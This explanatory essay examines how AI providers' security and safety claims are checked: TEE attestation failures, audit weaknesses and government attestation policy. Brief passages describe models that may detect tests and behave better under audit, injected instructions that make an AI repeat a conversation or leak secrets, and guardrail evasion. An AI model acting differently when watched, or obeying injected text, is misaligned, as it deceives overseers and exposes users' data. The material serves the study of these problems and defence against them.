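If nobody has tampered with the chip and every signature is valid, the clinic in the earlier example knows which program the vendor's server loaded. But it wanted to know that nobody else could read or keep the patient's notes, and the attestation doesn't prove that. The program may contain a mistake, use a setting that nobody measured, or pass the notes to an unprotected machine. In November 2026, attackers were able to read requests at Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that run models in trusted execution environments (TEEs), without having to break the hardware at either one.

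### Six audited systems

Kang's group audited six TEE-based AI inference systems in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* and found nine recurring kinds of failure. For example, a customer's checks could pass even though the service ran the wrong model, used generation settings that nobody had checked, or supplied no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

The wrong model can pass verification because a provider may run dozens of models, each with its own genuine attestation, so the customer's program has to compare the model named in the evidence with the one it requested. *Is private inference real yet?*, a dashboard where Miller publishes daily checks of providers' attestations, reports a case from 5 May 2026. A client program that made this comparison requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and found Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in its place. NEAR AI may have retired the older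 model and redirected requests, but a program that checked only signatures would have accepted the answer as DeepSeek's.

Generation settings, such as temperature, control how software picks words from the probabilities that a model calculates. Suppose a model, asked for something dangerous, assigns a probability of 0.9 to a refusal and 0.1 to a harmful answer. (Real models choose one token at a time, but the arithmetic is the same.) At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1, the harmful answer keeps its 10% chance. At *T* = 2, its chance rises to √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%. A provider could attest to the right software and weights and still serve a model that behaves much worse than the tested one, because one number in a settings file is different.

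Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU show only that both exist, unless something ties them to the same request. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) acknowledges a gap of this kind in dstack, the software that Phala and NEAR AI use to run programs in TEEs. dstack displayed GPU evidence without verifying NVIDIA's certificates and didn't enforce a link between the GPU and CPU. Phala fixed the verification but left a startup check of the GPU's protected mode for a later release. Processing time is a weak reason to omit the link, since the *OpenPcc* prototype combines both attestations and the work it adds to each request takes less than a tenth of the time the GPU spends running the model.

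The same update describes a verifier that could give a misleading answer even when the evidence was sound. It reported when a processor's firmware was outdated or revoked, but didn't reject the machine for it. It also returned a true-or-false value called is_valid, and a developer who read only that value could have accepted a machine with known flaws. Phala now enforces the firmware check by default and is phasing out the is_valid field. Phala found no sign that anyone had exploited the problem.

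Automated checks can also disagree with human reviewers. In May 2026, only one of the 22 entries on Miller's dashboard passed every automated check. None of the six entries for the provider Tinfoil did, two of them because the dashboard couldn't connect. Reviewers who had read Tinfoil's configuration still put Tinfoil in the higher of their two categories, because its operator couldn't change any setting that affected prompts. The dashboard also relied on a Phala tool that read signed results from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures, so a tick in the dashboard's GPU column was weaker evidence than it looked.

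### Settings that nobody measured

A measurement may cover a program but not everything the operator feeds into it. According to the dashboard, Phala's own models on a service called RedPill were starting from a development version of dstack that allows remote login. At startup, a script took a login key from the operator and installed it for the root user, who has full control of the machine. The measurement covered the script but not the key, so it was the same whether or not the operator supplied one. A customer could have found that the measurement matched the reference value while the operator was logged in. Phala could have prevented this by switching to the production version, which has no remote login.

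Three months later, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) described similar problems at Venice, an AI service that sends encrypted prompts through a gateway run by Phala. Bednar wrote software that connects to Venice and spent several days testing what the service's attestations cover.

| What Bednar found | What a valid attestation couldn't rule out |
|---|---|
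| The gateway built its program at startup, partly from stored files | A program that differed from the published code |
| Someone could install a root login key | An operator logged in to the protected machine |
| The approved settings allowed public logs and detailed error logs | Fragments of failed requests in those logs |
| The gateway recorded its check of the next machine, but a failure didn't stop the request | A prompt sent to an unapproved machine |
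| The measurements left out the serving software and the weights | A different model, or a program that stores prompts |

Bednar still considers this much better evidence than a promise not to log. That seems right, because an outsider could not have drawn up the table for an ordinary provider.

But reviewers can miss a flaw in public code. A customer of Venice sends a public key with each prompt, and the TEE uses it to encrypt the answer. The key travels in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. Miller reports that a researcher known as KTibow spotted the danger in November. An insider at Venice, or an intruder, could substitute their own key and read the answer. If they also added an instruction to repeat everything so far, the answer would contain the whole conversation. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar,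 had covered the same code and missed this flaw.

### Phala's November incident

The attacker who read requests at Phala had to exploit two weaknesses. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, writes that the attacker got into the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect, and that the breached server was running in the developer bypass mode. Kang writes that the hardware worked as designed throughout. A TEE isolates and measures whatever software the operator loads, including software that lets developers bypass its protection.

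Phala had some warning from outsiders before the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that production traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode, and Miller's dashboard had shown the remote-login problem since May. These may be separate faults.

Phala's public logs let an auditor check which software was running during the attack, but not which prompts the attacker read, since reading a request doesn't change a measurement. Customers depend on Phala's own investigation to find out what the attacker read.

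An unrelated incident in June did involve a change to protected machines. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), someone used a flaw in its cloud service to add a malicious startup script to some customers' machines. The script may have read passwords and other secrets after the machines decrypted them. If the measurement covered startup scripts, as it did on the RedPill machines, a customer who kept checking it could have noticed the change. In November, the same check would have worked only for a customer who had refused to approve software with a bypass mode.

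Nobody has confirmed that Phala was one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Miller writes that it "apparently" was, based on a post on X. He adds that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and stopped after 11 November. Either a removal or a pause for repairs would explain the stop. OpenRouter links to Phala's preliminary incident report but doesn't say whether it removed the company. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers on 1 December.

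### A flaw inside the TEE

NEAR AI's case is a better test of attestation, because its TEE was in use. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control address for loading new weights. Data sent to that address can run as code, so an operator should protect it with a password. Miller reports that NEAR AI never set one. It relied on its own proxy to keep outsiders away, and a bug in the proxy let a request through. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used these flaws to run code inside a protected server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have watched requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

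A customer who checked the server's attestation that day would probably have accepted it. The server had loaded the software and settings that NEAR AI intended, and the missing password was one of those settings.

Publishing the code nearly prevented the attack. Teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of the server software since July. In August it flagged the missing password, and in September it pointed out that only the proxy was blocking attackers. It missed the bug in the proxy and did not notice that the control address could run code. According to Miller, dstack has had one professional audit, in 2025, and no private inference provider he knows of pays rewards for flaws found in this software. More paid reviewers might well have found both of the problems teemoon missed.

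A break-in can also do damage after the operator has fixed the flaw that allowed it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes attestation reports that included no fresh data from the user's phone. An attacker who compromised one connection could have reused its report indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere in the world. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now includes a random number from each new connection in the report.

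Phala decided against a similar change to dstack. It argued that an attacker would first have to steal a key from inside a protected machine, and that the right response would be to stop accepting that machine's measurement. That response works only if somebody discovers the theft. The NEAR AI attack shows that outsiders can sometimes run code inside a TEE, where they might be able to copy a key, so Meta's approach seems safer.

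### Tools and outside services

An attestation covers only what is inside the "measured boundary", and much of a company's service may be outside it. NEAR AI's attacker also reached an internal system behind a discontinued chat product and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker took the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents from an older system without a TEE. The owners of those agents may have chosen NEAR AI for its private inference without realising that their agents didn't use it.

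Agents cross the boundary whenever they use an outside tool. Suppose the clinic's agent runs in a TEE and asks another company's database whether two drugs interact. The attestation can identify the code that sends the question, but it can't show whether the company stores the question or whether the answer is right. The company can also replace its data without changing any measurement the clinic checks. Its reply could even contain hidden instructions, like those on the café web page that led an agent to leak a secret.

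The database company could also run its service in a TEE, and the agent could check its attestation before each question. The agent would have to stop if the check failed, which Venice's gateway didn't do. Bednar found that Venice's encrypted service can't encrypt the structured instructions that agents send to tools, so his software has to guess them from the model's ordinary text. An agent typically works for a few exchanges and then breaks, which gives someone who needs a working agent a reason to give up the encryption.

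### When the provider changes the model

Even if a customer has checked everything, the system may be different a week later. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) study providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model to save money. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that routine maintenance can leave a security claim just as out of date.

They treat a model's name as the input to a function *r*. Given a name *i* and a context *c*, which can include the date, the user and the region, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that answers. A name is stable over a set of contexts if *r* gives the same configuration in all of them. If customers in France who use the name get a different configuration from the one an auditor tested in London, the auditor's finding may not apply to them, even on the day of the test.

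In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still held. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action after reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version fixed the problem.

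Published measurements would have helped in both cases. If OpenAI had restored the exact old configuration, the old hash would have reappeared, and researchers would have known that their earlier results applied again. A hash also reveals when a provider has trained a new model to give the old answers to an auditor's usual questions, which a fingerprinting test could miss.

A hash can reveal changes only in the components it covers. Ristea and Mavroudis list ten kinds of component that can affect behaviour: weights, system prompts, retrieval, tools, misuse classifiers, safety filters, inference settings, serving code, hardware and routing. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of changing in any week. After four weeks, the weights would be unchanged in 81% of cases (0.95⁴), but the whole configuration would be unchanged in only 13% (0.95⁴⁰). A customer who checked only the hash of the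 weights would usually see a match even if another component had changed.

Measuring all ten components would catch these changes, but the reference value would expire almost every month, often because of a harmless change. Hashing each component separately would help, since an auditor could repeat the safety tests after a change to the filters and perhaps skip them after a change to the routing.

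### Fixed safeguards and new attacks

Attackers also keep looking for ways around safeguards, which is a problem for any safeguard that never changes. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports protecting AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them. The proof extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms can express basic arithmetic and a program could list the axioms, some true statements can't be proved from them. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves other true statements unprovable.

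Gödel constructed a statement about its own provability. A much simpler argument than NIST's applies the same kind of self-reference to a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail *G* reads any program and always labels it "safe" or "harmful". An attacker writes a program that runs *G* on a copy of itself and then does the opposite of what *G* predicts. If the label is "safe", the program deletes the clinic's records, and if the label is "harmful", it does nothing, so *G* is wrong in both cases.

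This argument assumes that *G* always gives an answer, that the attacker can run an exact copy of it, and that *G* doesn't change afterwards. A guardrail could prevent the damage by accepting some false alarms, since a program it blocks can't delete anything. So the argument rules out a perfect guardrail of this kind, but not a very good one. It also doesn't give an error rate, and real guardrails such as Llama Guard make far more mistakes than the argument shows to be unavoidable.

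A matching hash shows that the server is still running the tested version of a guardrail. Once attackers publish a way around that version, a match also shows that the server is still vulnerable. A verifier therefore needs to withdraw old reference values as well as approve new ones, much as dstack's verifier now rejects outdated firmware. NEAR AI's customers, for instance, should no longer accept a measurement that includes the old version of SGLang.

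Frequent updates make it harder to keep test results current. Suppose a provider updates its guardrail every seven days and an independent test takes two days. If the provider installs each update immediately, customers have a test result for the version in use on only five days out of seven. If it waits for the test, they always have a current result, but they spend two extra days each week exposed to whatever the update fixes. If an attack is already under way, installing the update first is probably better. An attestation can at least show customers that they are using an untested version.

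### Models that suspect a test

An attested test result can also mislead when the model, software and settings stay the same. Some AI models have written during a safety test that it looks like a test. A model that detects signs of a test might behave better than it would with a real customer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of the rest. If it classifies 95% of an auditor's cases as tests, the auditor measures a failure rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. If it classifies only 10% of real conversations as tests, the failure rate there is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%. The auditor's figure would be correct and the signature on it valid, but the failure rate for customers would be more than six times as high.

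These numbers are invented, and the real difference could be zero. A model may suspect that it is being tested and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. The test score can't show whether the suspicion changes the model's behavior, because the score comes almost entirely from cases in which the model suspected a test.

An audit like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed wouldn't remove the doubt. It keeps the questions secret from the developer, but the model has to read them and may recognise that the situation is artificial. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly points out that a TEE can confirm which code an AI agent runs and a log can record what the agent did, but neither can verify that the agent's intent was legitimate.

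Auditors could get closer to real behaviour by measuring it on real requests. A program in a TEE could score a sample of customers' conversations and release only the totals, without anyone reading the conversations. The model would have no artificial scenario to recognise. But customers would have to agree to this, and the scoring program would have to detect misbehaviour without knowing the right answers in advance. The sample could also miss rare failures. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing no examples.

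## Who checks the controls that no machine can measure?

Many security controls are things people do, such as vetting the engineer who maintains a server. A program in a TEE could score every conversation a model has, and the scores still wouldn't show whether the company had vetted that engineer. The company can hash its record of what people did, but the hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since it was hashed.

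| Control | What a machine can record | What it can't show | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | The screening firm's signed result | Whether anyone acted on a bad result | Pick names from the payroll and ask the screening firm for their files |
| Separation of duties | Two keys approved a transfer of the weights | Whether two people held those keys | Interview both people, and try to get approval with one key |
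| Site security | Each use of a door pass | Someone who followed a colleague in | Visit and try the doors |
| Incident response | The time of each alert and each reply | Whether staff understood the alert | Run a surprise drill |
| A decision to delay a release | The release date | Who objected, and why the company went ahead | Read the minutes and talk to the people who objected |

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. Attestation could prove that the access software requires two keys. But if one engineer goes on holiday and leaves her key with the colleague who holds the other, the software works as before while one person can authorise access alone. An auditor might discover this by asking each of them separately how they handled last month's requests.

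Auditors can't interview everybody or read every file, so they take samples. Suppose a company with several thousand employees skipped the background check for 5% of them. An auditor who picks 25 files at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one missing check, and with 60 files the chance is 95%. But if the company skipped only one person out of 3,000, a sample of 60 has a 2% chance of including that person. A thief may need only one unvetted employee, so the auditor should check everyone who can access the weights and sample only the rest.

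The auditor also has to draw the sample, because a company that picks the 60 files itself will pick good ones. If the company supplies the staff list, it can leave people off. Comparing the list with payroll and door-pass records helps the auditor find who is missing.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

Most customers can't check these controls themselves, so they ask for an auditor's report. For American technology companies, this is usually a SOC 2 report, which follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report describes the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, often several months.

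In an audit report, the company describes its systems and signs a declaration that the description is accurate, which is a self-attestation. The auditor designs and runs tests for each control and writes the conclusions. The customer mainly needs the auditor's part, because the company could have published the rest on its own website.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that it says can get a company through such audits in days. In March 2026 an anonymous customer (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*) accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to audit firms that signed without checking. The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had left public, which linked to hundreds of customers' draft reports.

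The leak contained 494 SOC 2 files, and 493 of them shared the same clumsy sentence about security software on laptops. The figure people remember is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sentence comes from the description of the company's systems, which the company is supposed to write and can reasonably base on a template. The files also represent fewer than 494 customers, since some were tests in which somebody had typed "sdf" as the company's name.

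According to deepdelver, all 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor couldn't test the control for security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same missing word. All 259 also paired a control about cybersecurity insurance with a conclusion about something else.

Every report likewise stated that the company had lost no customers during the audit period, so the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000. Even with a 99% chance each, it would be about 7%.

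Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict while the spaces for the customer's description and signature were still blank, so the verdict can't have been based on a review of that description.

Delve's chief executive had denied the central claim months earlier, after an anonymous email first reached customers in December 2025. He told them that the email contained "falsified claims", that they were compliant and that their audit reports were valid. He blamed the exposed spreadsheet on human error. Delve also said in an article that no two of its audit reports were the same. A customer told deepdelver of another defence, that the drafts were only a starting point. That defence depends on the auditors having changed the drafts, but when deepdelver compared the draft and final reports of one company, Ziina, the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature.

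The leaked files are public, so anyone can repeat the counts. The allegations about what particular people at Delve knew rest on much weaker evidence, such as a name typed into a test entry. The author is also an unhappy customer who admits that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet about them during sales.

The low prices might have been a warning. deepdelver says that Delve's quote fell from $15,000 to $6,000 after a competitor was mentioned, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. A director of one of the audit firms later offered to arrange two audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work, hardly enough to examine 60 personnel files, let alone everything else.

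### What bound evidence would have caught

If the allegations are true, cryptography would have exposed some of the faults and made no difference to others.

| Alleged fault | Would integrity-bound evidence have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Conclusions existed before the customer supplied any evidence | Yes, if both had to enter a transparency log as soon as they were finished |
| Customers uploaded screenshots as proof of their laptops' settings | Yes, for settings that a security chip can measure |
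| Hundreds of reports used the same text | No, because changing the company's name changes the hash |
| Customers adopted ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place | No |
| Auditors signed without checking | No, because their signatures would be valid |

The second row would have mattered to deepdelver's own company, which had a few laptops without disk encryption. Deepdelver says Delve still approved the company under HIPAA, the US law on health records. A screenshot isn't tied to a particular laptop, so an employee with an unencrypted machine could upload a colleague's screenshot. If each laptop had been required to provide a signed measurement, the unencrypted ones would have failed the check.

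The log in the first row would catch only careless cheating. A platform could defeat it by logging invented minutes on Monday and the conclusions on Friday, so that the order looks right. To find out that a board never met, someone has to call a director and ask. The call takes ten minutes and requires no mathematics, but an auditor who depends on the platform for most of its work may not want to know the answer.

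### Four levels of assurance

SOC 2 also barely addresses the dangers specific to advanced AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits for the companies with the most capable models. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They grade the results by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so readers know how much an auditor took on trust.

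AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can vouch mainly for the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave progressively fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything that matters.

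Brundage and colleagues say the upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits to change that. To catch mistakes, an auditor has to look carefully at what the company shows it. AAL-4 is harder because the auditor also has to rule out deception, which means knowing that there is no second copy of the weights, no unlisted cluster of chips and no other set of minutes. Interviews help less here, since staff who are hiding something can agree on a story.

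Hardware attestation could supply part of what the upper levels need by identifying the software on each machine. But a frontier company may own its data centres, and an auditor at AAL-4 would have to assume the company might forge measurements with an attack like DDRop. The auditor would therefore need to control access to the machines as well as read their reports. A report from one machine also can't rule out the existence of others.

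Attestation seems more immediately useful for keeping an ordinary audit up to date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For a finding about a guardrail, one condition could be an unchanged measurement, which customers' software can check automatically. A finding about staff vetting might depend on the same screening policy still applying, and someone would have to ask whether it does.

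Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies and would have more work if the paper's advice were followed. These co-authors are therefore not neutral about the need for auditors, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

### METR at Anthropic

Reviews of Anthropic's documents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show what an informed outsider can find without inspecting a machine. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence didn't support it. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey with 20 answers, that would move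 the result by five percentage points.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

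Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

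Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, since a finding that some technique doubled research speed would interest every competitor. But METR says much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and outsiders can't examine it to reach their own interpretation. They must now rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is a real improvement as long as METR is willing to disagree with its host.

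In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company assessing its own models has an obvious reason to decide, in a borderline case, that they have not crossed the threshold.

Cryptography could make redaction a little safer. An evaluator could publish a hash of the full report alongside the redacted version. If a regulator or court later obtained the full report, it could confirm that nobody had changed it since the hash was published. The evaluator should add a long, secret random number to the full text before hashing it, so that nobody can work out a redacted figure by trying every likely value.

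### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

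Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the help but thinks, with some justification, that this looks a lot like contract work.

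Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms for an outside assessment. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

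| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
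| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to say how redactions affected the conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit on Transluce's publications matters because companies may use their most capable models internally for some time before release. Transluce will test at least one such model, but the public won't see those results. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. The committee is part of the organisation under assessment, though it may still be diligent.

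Another restriction affects interviews, the main tool for checking controls that a hash can't verify. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar it from publishing information from talks with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", which is a self-attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning in order to meet a deadline. If no document records the warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI signs a statement that it's true. OpenAI has some reason for the rule, since employees can be mistaken and a stray remark could reveal a secret. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that interviews are meant to obtain. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to sign, and how this limits its conclusions.

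METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 for the risks it covers, and Transluce's pilot closer to AAL-1, by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. None of these assessments is a general audit of security controls. A customer can't learn from a study of deceptive models whether the company vets its cleaners or keeps visitors out of the server room.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks even the word "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a company's revenue because everyone agrees on what revenue means, whereas AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim like "our model won't try to escape human control", but a much weaker one to auditing ordinary controls. A claim like "two people approve every transfer of the weights" is either true or false,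 and auditors have long checked similar rules in banks.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and an engineer with a complaint would probably say less in front of a colleague.

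An evaluator's independence depends partly on its finances. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work, and there is no settled way to fund it.

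METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. For its OpenAI pilot, Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and a place to work. Refusing fees removes one conflict of interest, but it limits how many companies a nonprofit can evaluate. The evaluator also still depends on the company for access, without which it has nothing to report.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these METR staff, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The last point is the most serious. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, which weakens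 the comparison Anthropic's chief executive has made between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that friendship has not softened its judgement so far.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving to or from a company they audit. They also propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Similar inspections of SOC 2 auditors could have caught the copying that deepdelver describes, since anyone who compared a few of the leaked Type II reports would have found the same missing word in each.

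More auditors also mean more places from which an attacker could steal secrets, so when an AI company lets in evaluators to check how well it guards its weights, somebody needs to check the evaluators' security too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

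## What do governments accept as proof of security?

Governments buy software from far more companies than they could send evaluators to. Between 2022 and 2026, the US government mainly handled this by having an executive at each company sign a form. Other US schemes add outside assessors or automated checks. None of these schemes requires companies to support their security claims with cryptographic attestation, and neither do the AI laws in the EU, California and New York.

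### The federal software form

In 2020, hackers allegedly working for Russia broke into US agencies by hiding malicious code in a SolarWinds software update. The company signed the update and sent it to customers without noticing the code. President Biden responded in May 2021 by ordering agencies to use only software from companies that attest to following secure development practices.

*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required agencies to get, at minimum, a self-attestation from a software producer before using its products. An agency could also demand an outside assessment of a critical product, or ask for supporting records such as a software bill of materials. A company that didn't follow a required security practice could still sell its software if it disclosed the gap, explained how it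 was limiting the risk and supplied an acceptable plan to fix it. Neither the company nor the agency could publish these disclosures, which kept them from attackers but also from other customers.

*Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) postponed the deadlines and narrowed the rule. Agencies no longer needed a self-attestation for free public software such as web browsers, because users can't negotiate with the companies that make it. The rule therefore depended more on the government's bargaining power than on how much harm the software could cause, since a flaw in a browser can expose every computer in an agency.

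The form CISA released in March 2024 let a company attach an approved assessor's report instead of signing. A company that could sign after a few hours of paperwork had little reason to pay for an assessment. For riskier purchases, NIST suggests stronger evidence, including site visits, continuous monitoring and lower-level technical records.

### A plan to check the forms

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have required CISA to check some of the forms. The order states that some vendors commit to security practices but leave well-known vulnerabilities unfixed (Federal Register, 2025).

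Under the plan, vendors would send CISA machine-readable attestations and "high-level artifacts", records that support them. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and test a sample against the records. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the vendors and software versions, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

Checking even a small sample of the forms might have deterred lying. With the earlier figures of a $1 million gain and a $20 million penalty, lying stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes 5%. CISA could have reached 5% by checking a tenth of the forms and spotting half of the false ones among them.

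The records would not necessarily have been integrity-bound evidence. Vendors could have typed them by hand, and putting a claim in a machine-readable format does not verify it. But a vendor could have submitted signed build provenance, and CISA could have compared the hash in it with the hash of the software an agency had installed.

President Trump cancelled the plan in June 2025. Executive Order 14306, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 11 June, deleted the passage on submitting and checking attestations but kept NIST's work on guidance for secure software development. The White House objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" in *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025).

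Leiserson (2025), in *Rapid Reaction*, pointed out that Trump had left Biden's 2021 order alone. Vendors still had to sign the form, but CISA no longer had instructions to check a sample. Those checks had not started when they were cancelled, because they depended on a change to procurement regulations that was still pending.

### The form becomes optional

On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement as well. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded both of Young's memoranda and made each agency responsible for deciding what evidence it needs. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may continue to use the form, and their contracts may require a bill of materials on request.

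Vought's reasons were that the old rule put compliance ahead of real investment in security, distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware.

SAFECode, a software industry group, replied that the form wasn't especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already meet its requirements. Its main complaint had been that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. SAFECode also valued having one form for the whole government, because if every agency wrote its own, vendors would spend time on paperwork instead of on security, and agencies would need scarce experts to write the requirements.

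Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, made a similar argument in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, citing the government's estimate of how long the form takes. He added that the government had given up a chance to use its purchasing power to improve software for everyone, and had not replaced the rule.

The critics are right about the paperwork, but the estimate leaves out the cost of adopting the practices, which could be large for a small company that doesn't already follow them. Vought is right that the form ignored hardware, but OMB could have added a hardware requirement. Making the form optional doesn't protect anyone from insecure hardware. Neither side offers data on whether companies that signed the form had fewer breaches, so "unproven" is a fair description of both the form and the new policy.

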